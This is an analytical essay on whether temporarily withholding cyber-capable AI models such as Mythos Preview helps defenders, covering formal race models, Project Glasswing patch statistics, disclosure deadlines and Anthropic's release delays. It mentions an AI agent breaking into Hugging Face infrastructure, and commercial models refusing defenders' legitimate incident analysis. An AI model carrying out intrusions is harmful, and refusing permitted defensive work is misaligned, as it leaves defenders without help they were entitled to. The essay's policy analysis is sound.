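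Pathogens lie somewhere between software and missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave them to future work, but the conditions suggest why defense is slow. A software patch removes the flaw and costs almost nothing to copy. A vaccine doesn't eliminate the virus, often gives only partial protection, and has to be manufactured in doses for each person. A new pathogen may also need a new vaccine. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and American and British regulators authorized the first vaccines exceptionally quickly, that December. A six-month head start would still have run out before the first authorization, and long before most people had received a dose.

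Masks and air filtration are more promising because they work against many airborne pathogens, including ones nobody has identified yet, much as a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws. Once hospitals and offices had good filtration, a designer of new airborne viruses would gain less from a better model. But installing it takes years of construction work, which AI can speed up only so much.

### Where a window is likely to close

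An attacker's advantage is most likely to fade where repairs remove weaknesses for good and reach users automatically, and where defenders find weaknesses faster than new ones appear. It is also more likely to fade if attackers cannot regain it just by buying more of the same weapon, as they could with missiles. A browser that updates itself meets all of these conditions. A hospital running its own old software lacks automatic repairs and probably lacks the staff to search for flaws, though better tools and outside help could change both.

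The same model can therefore give attackers an advantage for perhaps months against browsers and years against hospitals, while some controllers stay vulnerable until their owners scrap them. Limiting access to the model until every defender has caught up could make the limit close to permanent, and it would stop protecting the slowest ones anyway once attackers had a substitute, which recently has taken around half a year. A limit can plausibly cover the time that fast-moving defenders need, but slower ones will need money, staff and replacement equipment even after it ends.

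## When a head start helps: three formal models

The third premise is that a limit delays attackers more than defenders. Whether even fast-moving defenders get enough time depends on this. Researchers have modeled this kind of race mathematically, first for keeping single software flaws secret and, in 2026, for access to whole AI models.

### Deadlines for publishing a software flaw

A researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's software usually reports it privately to the vendor and publishes the details later. Publishing at once would let attackers use the flaw before a patch exists, but promising never to publish would give the vendor little reason to hurry. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this as a game between the vendor and a social planner, such as a public body that coordinates reports. The planner decides how long the flaw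 stays secret, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. Left alone, the vendor typically takes longer than is best for society, so the planner does better by shortening the secret period to get the patch out sooner.

Suppose a vendor can write a patch in 60 days if it hurries, but takes 200 days if nobody presses it. While the flaw is secret, a few attackers may find it independently, and customers lose an average of $1,000 a day. If the details are public and there is no patch, customers lose $50,000 a day.

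| Deadline | Patch released | Days secret and unpatched | Days public and unpatched | Customers' losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate publication | Day 60 | 0 | 60 | $3,000,000 |
| 30 days | Day 60 | 30 | 30 | $1,530,000 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | 90 | 0 | $90,000 |
| None | Day 200 | 200 | 0 | $200,000 |

The best deadline gives the vendor some time, but not unlimited time. A 60-day deadline would cut the losses to $60,000, but it would cost the vendor more and leave no margin for error.

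In Arora and colleagues' full model, the vendor also chooses how good its patch is, and more time does not always produce a better one. In another version, some customers can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off the affected feature. The planner can then set a shorter deadline, although the total cost to society sometimes rises because of the harm to customers who have no workaround.

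The industry's usual deadline of 90 days is a practical judgment. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, says it wanted a deadline that was ambitious, fair and realistically achievable. For over a decade before it adopted the deadline, its researchers had let vendors set the timetable. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws that the team had reported with a 90-day deadline, counting those fixed in a 14-day grace period. The team normally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing details, so that users have time to install it.

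Other things also changed over those years, so the deadline may not be the only cause of the improvement. But *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) cites a 2010 study by Arora and others, which also found that disclosure makes vendors release patches sooner.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for this system to work. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the vendor must patch it before someone else rediscovers it, and users must have time to install the patch before attackers can turn it into an exploit. AI threatens all three. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery within 90 days is 1.4%. If AI raised the annual figure to 50%, the 90-day chance would be about 16%, and a shorter deadline might be better.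 Project Zero already allows only seven days for flaws that attackers are using.

The old schedule has held up so far. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, but the times from report to fix and from disclosure to attack did not change noticeably. Those times don't measure how often attackers independently find flaws that vendors are still patching.

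### Who finds a substitute first

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, applies the same structure to AI models. Attackers who find a substitute take the place of attackers who rediscover a flaw, and defenders who put protections in place take the place of the vendor with its patch. A developer with a dangerous model chooses among four policies:

- controlled access, through its own servers or for approved users, with no end date;
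- a defender-first period, after which it publishes the weights;
- immediate release of open weights with safeguards, which skilled users can remove;
- immediate release of open weights with minimal restrictions.

Commey distinguishes two kinds of attacker. Sophisticated attackers, such as intelligence services and well-funded gangs, will look for a substitute if they can't get the model. Opportunistic attackers mostly act only when access is easy. There are also many scattered defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, and most of them have no special access either.

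Sophisticated attackers acquire a substitute at rate s, and these scattered defenders do so at rate d. A rate of 2 per year means an average wait of six months. The rates of independent routes add, so if theft has a rate of 0.5 and rival releases a rate of 1.5, then s is 2. Commey assumes that waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of acquiring a substitute in the next month is the same however long someone has already waited.

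Commey then adds up the time for which each group has the capability, giving less weight to later years. With a discount rate of ρ, the expected total for attackers is

s / (ρ(s + ρ))

and the same expression with d in place of s gives the total for defenders. The expression increases with the acquisition rate, so restriction gives attackers more access time than defenders exactly when s is greater than d.

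In Commey's baseline, s is 0.95, d is 0.70 and ρ is 0.35, so attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43 years. Under the formula, attackers get 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 1.90. Both would get 2.86 if the developer released the model at once. Attackers therefore lose 0.77 discounted years to the restriction and defenders lose 0.95, so the third premise is false for these two groups.

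The mathematics is elementary, as Commey acknowledges, and it doesn't show which group is faster in practice. Attackers may often be faster because they can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, which a law-abiding hospital won't do. A published substitute may also be easier for a rich attacker to use than for a small hospital, which is unlikely to have the 64 or more AI chips that Moonshot AI recommended for running its open-weight model Kimi K3.

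Safeguards can also delay defenders who do have access to a model. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its security team first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Commey cautions that this does not mean open release would have prevented the intrusion.

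In other cases defenders may find a substitute faster, because they can openly buy a rival product. Commey gives an example with s = 0.2 and d = 1.5. After a year of restriction, there is an 82% chance that attackers still lack a substitute, but only a 22% chance that defenders do. Immediate release would therefore add 3.7 times as much expected capability to attackers as to defenders.

Restricting access can also be right when sophisticated attackers are faster than defenders, because it still stops opportunistic attackers. Opportunistic attackers have few other ways to get the capability, so they would gain almost the full benefit of a public release. If a foreign intelligence service already has an equivalent model, restricting access won't stop it, but may still stop a teenager with a grudge against his school.

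### The chance that defenders finish in time

Selected defenders in a defender-first period don't need a substitute, because they get the model immediately. But they still have to turn it into protection. Let m be the rate at which they do so, and t the length of the period in years. The head start works if they finish before attackers acquire a substitute and before the public release. Commey shows that the probability of this is

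[m / (m + s)] · (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would finish before attackers if the period had no end. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the period ends.

Suppose defenders need two years on average (m = 0.5) and attackers three months (s = 4), and the period lasts one year. The first factor is 0.5/4.5, or 1/9, and the second is 0.989, so the head start works with a probability of about 0.11. Extending the period cannot raise this above 1/9, because the attackers will probably have won already.

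In the baseline, defenders need about five months (m = 2.5), attackers need a little over a year (s = 0.95), and the period lasts 1.72 years. The probability reaches 0.60 after six months, 0.70 after a year and about 0.72 by the end of the period, so the last eight or nine months add only two percentage points.

Open-weight models have recently followed restricted ones after around half a year. If attackers acquire substitutes at that pace on average, s is 2. With some illustrative deployment times, the formula gives these results:

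| Defender | Average time to deploy protection | Chance of success, six-month limit | Chance of success, no end date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browser that updates itself | 1 month | 86% | 86% |
| Well-staffed company | 5 months | 49% | 55% |
| Hospital with old software | 2 years | 14% | 20% |
| Water utility | 10 years | 3% | 5% |

A limit longer than six months would help none of them much. Faster deployment would be more useful for the hospital and the utility. If the hospital could cut its average deployment time from two years to six months, its chance of success with a six-month limit would rise from 14% to 43%.

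These percentages are rough, partly because of the exponential distribution. It implies a 15% chance that attackers get a substitute in the first month, whereas the lag of open-weight models has been fairly regular. If attackers always needed exactly six months, the company's chance would be 70% instead of 49%. The formula overstates the utility's chance because it allows a small probability that ten years of work will be finished in a few weeks.

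The bigger problem is that nobody knows s. Commey warns that the lag between closed and open-weight models is not the same as the time an attacker needs.

### Which policy comes out best

Commey compares the four policies by their social welfare, which is a policy's benefits minus its expected harm and minus an extra penalty for irreversible effects, such as the spread of copied weights. The units are arbitrary, and a less negative score is better. Commey calculates the scores first with the baseline inputs, then with 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs.

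| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defender-first period (1.72 years at the baseline) | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

In the baseline case, the defender-first period narrowly performs best, even though sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than scattered defenders do. Commey advises against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum. The chance of a successful head start barely rises after the first year, so the extra time presumably helps in the model by keeping opportunistic attackers out for longer and postponing the irreversible cost of releasing weights.

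Commey writes that the shares in the last column "carry no probability or confidence interpretation," so the 31% is not the chance that a defender-first period is the right policy. The shares depend on which combinations the calculation includes. When Commey narrowed the input ranges, controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations, and when Commey widened them, in 32.3%. Many results are also close. Of the defender-first period's 642 wins, 118 were by less than 0.01 units.

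The share of combinations favoring controlled access falls from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of attacker acquisition rates to 12.9% in the fastest, but rises from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest. In this model, the case for keeping control depends at least as much on how many amateurs a release would enable as on China and other capable adversaries, who tend to be the focus of debates about whether restriction works.

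All the welfare inputs are illustrative. Commey lists six quantities that someone would have to measure before applying the model to a real decision, including s, d and the time from access to working protection. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides some early evidence on part of that time. Mosk found that firms in Project Glasswing fixed reported flaws as quickly as before while disclosing more than twice as many, but could not observe whether users installed the patches.

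### A race between patches and exploits

Landolt and colleagues model the contest in more detail. A defender and an attacker compete over one to three flaws for 48 weekly rounds. The defender has to detect a flaw, then write, test and release a patch. Users then take nine weeks to install it. The attacker has to detect the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also work backward from it to an exploit. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on the AI model it has.

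Nobody has measured these chances, so Landolt and colleagues asked a panel of five simulated experts, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, to estimate them from test results for five models. If a step succeeds with probability k each week, it takes 1/k weeks on average. For a single flaw, the panel's estimates imply roughly these average times:

| Model that both sides use | Weeks to a working exploit | Weeks to a released patch |
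| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |

When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the modeled attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare hardly changed, from −13.79 to −13.22, where one unit is the weekly damage from a flaw that no user has patched. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Both sides get faster, but users still take nine weeks to install a patch, so an attacker who is ready earlier has longer to exploit unpatched users.

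Landolt and colleagues attribute the result to the defender's longer list of tasks, but the panel's estimates suggest another cause. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the weekly chance of writing an exploit rose more than sixfold, from 0.04 to 0.26, while the chance of writing a patch rose less than fourfold, from 0.09 to 0.31. The defender went from slightly ahead to behind. Equal access to a model that improved patching more than exploitation might have produced a different result.

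The Red Queen result and Garfinkel and Dafoe's expectation that defenders will gain once both sides search thoroughly enough can both hold. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider how many flaws remain and assume immediate repair, whereas Landolt and colleagues consider who acts first on a few flaws that users repair slowly. Better AI models could leave software with fewer flaws while making each remaining one more dangerous in its first weeks. Installing updates faster would reduce that danger. In Landolt and colleagues' model, attackers stop using published patches to build exploits once users install updates within about two weeks.

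### The 24-week head start for Mythos Preview

In this formal model, the developer chooses how many weeks the defender has the new AI model before the attacker gets it. Withholding it from both sides achieves nothing, because the defender benefits from having a better model than the attacker. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the best head start is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate release, it lowers the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27 and raises the defender's welfare by 3.48. Keeping the attacker at the level of Opus 4.6 raises welfare by 3.75, so a temporary limit achieves most of the possible gain.

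This supports a temporary limit in general better than the specific figure of 168 days. With one flaw instead of two, the best length is 12 weeks (84 days). The model takes too much computation to solve for more than a few flaws, and Anthropic's partners were dealing with thousands.

The length also depends on the cost of delay, which Landolt and colleagues could not measure. They set it at 0.05 units a week, within the range that makes the developer's choice of length non-trivial. At that rate, a 24-week limit has a delay cost of 1.2 units and a gain of 3.48. If the cost of delay were more than about 0.145 units a week, a 24-week limit would be worse than immediate release, although a shorter one might still be worthwhile.

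Landolt and colleagues tested the capability estimates by varying them at random within the spread of the panel's answers. A head start remained best in 80% to 95% of runs, depending on the pair of models. However, that spread may be much smaller than the real uncertainty, because the panel was five copies of GPT-5.1 with different job descriptions, and they probably share many of the same errors.

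Two simplifications matter more for the third premise. The model has only one defender, and that defender gets the new AI model immediately. The limit therefore delays no defenders in this model, whereas the scattered defenders in Commey's model may wait longer than the attackers.

The attacker gets the new capability only when the developer releases it, not through theft or a rival model. Commey's acquisition rates give an idea of how much this assumption matters. At the baseline rate of 0.95, the chance that attackers still have no substitute after 168 days is about 65%. At a rate of 2, in line with the recent lag of open-weight models, it is about 40%. A newer model could also appear before the 168 days are over and start another race.

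The model also assumes that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which unrealistically helps the defender. But it assumes that the attacker cares only about causing damage, not about its own costs, which probably makes the model too pessimistic.

### The promise to release

In all three models, whoever sets the deadline keeps to it. Google's Project Zero has shown that this is possible for software flaws. It has disclosed 95 flaws for which users had no patch. It has extended the deadline in only ten of 2,103 cases, including those of Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor flaws for which it allowed 216 days. Vendors therefore have good reason to expect it to keep to the next deadline.

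An AI developer would find it harder to be so strict. Project Zero argues that publishing an unpatched flaw does little harm, because attackers usually need several flaws and much further work to build an attack. Releasing a model that can find the flaws and do the work could do far more harm. If hospitals were still unprotected on the release date, the developer would be under strong pressure to postpone, and hospitals that expected a postponement would have less reason to hurry.

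In the two newer models, by Commey and by Landolt and colleagues, a deadline does not change how fast defenders work. Both models therefore omit the main benefit that Arora and colleagues found in deadlines, and may undervalue a release date that defenders believe. But Commey's score for a defender-first period does include the benefits of the eventual public release, which a developer that keeps postponing that release would not deliver.

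Landolt and colleagues assume that a developer loses something with every week it delays release. But Commey points out that controlled access also protects the developer's subscription revenue and its hold over customers. A developer that earns enough this way would gain from each extra week, and would no longer have the incentive to release that Landolt and colleagues build into their model.

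## What happened when AI companies held models back for defenders

The best-known early case of a developer holding a model back ended in a full release, though a developer that profits from holding a model back may keep finding reasons to do so. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the weights of the largest in November.

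By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, two computer science graduates from Brown University had already published a replica. OpenAI said in its final announcement that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its best detector recognized about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company considered too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI ended the limit after nine months because the feared harm had not appeared, although defenses had not caught up. OpenAI also had little to lose, since it sold no access to GPT-2.

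### Project Glasswing, April to June 2026

With Project Glasswing, Anthropic tried to use the delay to strengthen defenses. The think tank IAPS had proposed a similar approach, called differential access, in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). Developers would promote low-risk security tools widely, screen the users of riskier ones, and withhold the most dangerous capabilities by default, while looking for ways to let some defenders benefit. Anthropic treated Mythos Preview roughly like the last category, limiting it to about 50 organizations on April 7.

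On May 22, Anthropic reported that these partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6.

Progress was slower in open-source software. Anthropic had itself scanned more than 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview, which reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be high or critical. Anthropic had disclosed an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

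Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days its policy gives them before it publishes a flaw. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some fixes. Mythos Preview was also adding work to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably leaves out unpatched flaws.

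Companies fixing their own code were much faster than open-source projects. Customers of a new product, Claude Security, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to open-source projects' dependence on volunteers. The comparison suggests that lack of access to the best model was not the main obstacle for most defenders, though the flaws Opus 4.7 found may have been easier to fix.

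On June 2, 2026, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new partners included power, water and healthcare organizations, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 arrived after about three months.

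### Safeguards as the condition for release

In both updates, Anthropic made general release conditional on safeguards against misuse. On June 2 it wrote that it had not yet built robust enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other AI developer had either. One week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic may have been close to finishing the safeguards on June 2, or it may have decided that passing requests to a weaker model made less robust safeguards acceptable.

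The public had waited nine weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and then the June export controls interrupted access to Fable 5 as well.

If Anthropic had instead waited for maintainers to patch, say, half of the serious flaws it had reported, it could not have released Fable 5 in June, because the last published count was 75 patched out of 530, or 14%. A reasonable argument for the condition it chose is that if filters reliably keep attackers from using a model's hacking skills, the public can use the model for everything else long before hospitals have updated their software.

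However, such a release doesn't settle when the public will get the hacking skills too. Better filters wouldn't settle it either, since they are meant to keep those skills restricted. There would be reason to remove the filters only if defenses improved or a substitute made the filters pointless.

The condition also leaves Anthropic to decide whether the filters it builds and tests are good enough. Outsiders can look for ways around a filter once it is in use, but they had no published threshold to check the June decision against. A patching condition would have been easier to check, at least for open-source software, but the release date would then have depended on volunteers outside Anthropic's control. That condition would also have given Anthropic a reason to help them patch faster.

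### Access to Mythos models since October

In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing's invitation-only access with an application process. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers for security professionals, all of which include Mythos 5.1, the restricted model at the time. Blanco's *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (2026) lists them as Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Red teams attack their own organization, or a client, to find its weaknesses.

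Everyone else gets models such as Fable 5.1, whose safeguards block most cybersecurity work. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards also block some legitimate programming. It kept the same division with Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 in November.

Many more defenders can get access now than in April, but the restriction looks less temporary than Glasswing did, because Anthropic says it will add new models to the tiers as they appear. For skills at the level of Mythos Preview, the public filters have had less effect on capable attackers since September, when those attackers gained an alternative in GLM-5.3. The filters still stop people who lack the hardware or knowledge to run an open-weight model, and still withhold whatever the newer Mythos models do better.

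Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" as it announced a new program for critical infrastructure and open-source software. By the company's assessment, then, six months had not been enough, and attackers already had a comparable model.

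### How many flaws maintainers had patched by November

Anthropic's explanation for the low number of patches in May can be checked against later figures. The totals for all severities are directly comparable, though the figures for serious flaws are not. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May totals for reports and patches in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) published new totals on November 2.

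| Open-source flaws of all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Anthropic sent maintainers 3,491 new reports during this period and learned of 532 new patches, about one for every six or seven reports.

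Anthropic's first reason, that it was still early, can explain only part of the May figure. By November, all 1,596 flaws reported in May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, 967 would still have had no known patch. Many of the other reports in the November total were recent, so the 12% will probably rise.

Some of these reports didn't need a patch. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first, often because the maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. Cornelißen (2026) recounts in *Glasswing* that Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, spent hours examining five "confirmed" findings from Mythos in May and was left with one low-severity flaw. Of 34 later reports that curl published, its maintainers rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity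 and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, puts the number of fixes much lower, at 217, only 15 more than in early September. Cornelißen explains that Anthropic's public list marks 217 findings as "fixed", while its total of 629 also includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the report. The larger number is therefore the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have repaired, although neither number measures how many users have installed the patches.

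The open-source figures also leave out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. Mosk found that Glasswing firms did not get slower at fixing flaws, which suggests that these companies coped better than the volunteers did. The head start seems to have helped most where the organization with the model also owned the code and employed people to repair it.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and inferred that the danger was exaggerated. That inference may be right, but successful patching would produce the same result. The count also omits vulnerabilities that Anthropic has not published, which include most of the unpatched ones.

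Human review of the findings became the main constraint. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had found over 29,000 suspected flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000. The company's new service scans open-source projects for free and sends the findings directly to maintainers who sign up. Maintainers get the reports faster but have to check them themselves.

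### Shorter deadlines for maintainers

In November Anthropic decided that it could no longer expect a flaw to stay secret for 90 days. For reports sent from January 1, 2027, its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers 30 days to fix a serious flaw and 45 days to fix any other. The company says that different models increasingly find the same bugs as their abilities improve.

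Anthropic had not enforced the old deadline strictly. Some serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Google's Project Zero, by contrast, almost never grants extensions. Anthropic will also negotiate separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. That is sensible for a power plant that can't shut down for a patch, but it means the slowest defenders have no fixed deadline.

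A maintainer who receives a report from Anthropic in January will know when the secrecy ends, but a programmer whose work Fable's filters block doesn't know when the block will end.

### OpenAI's vetted models

OpenAI has also reserved some of its models' hacking abilities for vetted users, through offerings such as Daybreak, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. Its September plan for advanced cybersecurity work with Astra started with a small group of testers.

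By starting with a small group, OpenAI implies that more people will get access later. But outsiders can hold it to this only if it names a date, a test result or a level of defense that will trigger wider access. Separate cyber models also make it easier to restrict access indefinitely, because the company can keep improving its public model while selling the cyber model only to approved customers. OpenAI had no such product in 2019, when it published GPT-2's weights.

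### Amodei's three delays

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced further delays, which news reports described differently. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in general releases, while Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a delay in training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported a six-week delay in a model's release. In the essay itself, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes three separate delays.

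| What Anthropic delayed | What it wanted to improve | When the delay ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General release of new frontier models | Classifiers that detect misuse | When the classifiers meet Anthropic's standard |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Testing, monitoring and controls | No date given |
| Pretraining, the first stage of training, of its next model | Security of the model's weights, and alignment | January at the earliest |

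The pretraining delay, of at least six weeks, is the only one with a stated length. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also describes the six weeks as a delay to training, as the essay does, and adds that Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Of the three, the paused release is the most like Glasswing, and when the pause ends again depends on safeguards. Amodei writes, in the passage Johnson quotes, that Anthropic found its classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." Filters that Anthropic considered good enough for Fable 5 in June may therefore be inadequate for a stronger model. Under this condition, the release would not come any sooner if defenders made the software that the model could attack safer.

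The training delay gives defenders more time with current models before the next one arrives, provided that rivals don't build a comparable model first. Unlike holding back a finished model, it gives defenders no tool that attackers lack, because nobody can use a model that doesn't exist yet. Better security for the weights could also keep attackers from stealing later models while defenders have a head start.

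Anthropic gives up part of its lead by pausing pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over China. If Chinese developers keep their pace, defenders would have correspondingly less time with Anthropic's next model before an equivalent appeared.

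Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay costs Anthropic. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a serious loss, although other news may have moved the price.

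Amodei also wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds until safety and security improve to match. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested letting a federal center decide when a pause is warranted. Without such a law, Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin training.

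## How to tell that an offense window has opened or closed

Outsiders will have little evidence they can use to check Anthropic's January decision. A limit that ends when defenders have caught up needs better evidence, and the fourth premise of the argument for temporary limits is that such evidence exists.

Evidence about models and attackers helps show when an offense window has opened, and evidence about how quickly and widely repairs are made helps show when it has closed.

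### What the model can do

Capability tests usually give the earliest warning because developers can run them before anyone else has the model. The tests measure what an attacker could do with the model, for instance against simulated company networks like AISI's, but not whether any attacker has it or how real defenders would respond.

A model's low score on a test is only weak evidence that it is safe. IAPS reports that letting models process ten times as much text in some of AISI's tests improved their performance by up to 59%. It also reports that purpose-built attack software can help them further. An attacker with a bigger budget than the testers may therefore get better results from the same model.

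Trials with people test more directly how much a model helps a novice. Researchers give some participants the model and others only the internet, then compare what the two groups achieve. These trials are slow, and the volunteers are usually less motivated than a real attacker.

### What attackers have

Open-weight releases are the easiest substitutes to put a date on because they are public, while theft and private development may stay secret. Commey counts a substitute only if it is adequate for the capability in question. A model might match the restricted one at finding flaws but be unable to carry out a whole intrusion by itself. Its release would then open a window for only some kinds of attack.

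Observed attacks are stronger evidence that attackers have a capability and use it. In May 2026 Google reported that, for the first time, it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that has no patch yet) that it believed AI had developed. Google thinks it may have prevented a large-scale attack. IAPS describes a lone attacker who reportedly used AI to break into nine Mexican government organizations and took hundreds of millions of citizens' records.

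*71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, still only 8% of the threat reports tracked by the security company Rapid7 involved AI in an operational role, and people still chose the targets. A Rapid7 vice president said that AI had caused an explosion in the discovery of flaws but not in their exploitation. Consistent with this, Rapid7 (2026) recorded 8,539 new serious flaws in the second quarter, twice as many as a year earlier, while the number of newly exploited ones stayed at about 40.

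However, these counts miss attacks in which AI leaves no trace, such as when someone finds a flaw with AI and exploits it by hand. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, used data from VulnCheck and others to check 1,061 published flaws that AI had helped to find. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same as the rate for all flaws. This is reassuring about published flaws, but it leaves out any that attackers have found and kept secret.

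### How fast attackers and defenders act

Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit a flaw vary widely, mostly because they cover different flaws. Rapid7's average covers serious flaws. Garrity counts every flaw whose exploitation first became known in the first half of 2026, including old flaws. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, counts an attack that comes before the patch as a negative time in its estimate (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

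Estimates of repair times differ for similar reasons. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, uses records from the security company Qualys and measures repair time from when someone detects the flaw. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, describes a study that measures it from when the flaw becomes public. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites Verizon's figure for the time to full resolution, which rose from 32 days to 43.

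| What the figure measures | Data from | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure to exploitation, average | April 2026 | 20 hours | IAPS |
| Disclosure to exploitation of serious flaws, average | Third quarter of 2026 | 3 days | Pogorelec |
| Publication to first known exploitation, median | First half of 2026 | 80 days | Garrity |
| Patch to exploitation, mean | 2025 | −7 days | Kutscher |
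| Detection to repair, median | 2025 | 9 days | Abbasi |
| Time to full resolution, mean | Mostly 2025 | 43 days | Center for Internet Security |
| Disclosure to repair of exploited flaws, median | February 2026 | 87 days | Poireault |

Rapid7's 3 days and the 87 days in the last row describe different flaws, so the difference between them doesn't measure the attackers' lead. Average times to exploitation also tend to be too low for recent flaws, because a dataset compiled in April can include a flaw disclosed in March only if attackers exploited it within weeks. This may partly explain the 20-hour figure. Still, every repair time in the table is longer than three days, so attackers probably reach many machines before they are patched.

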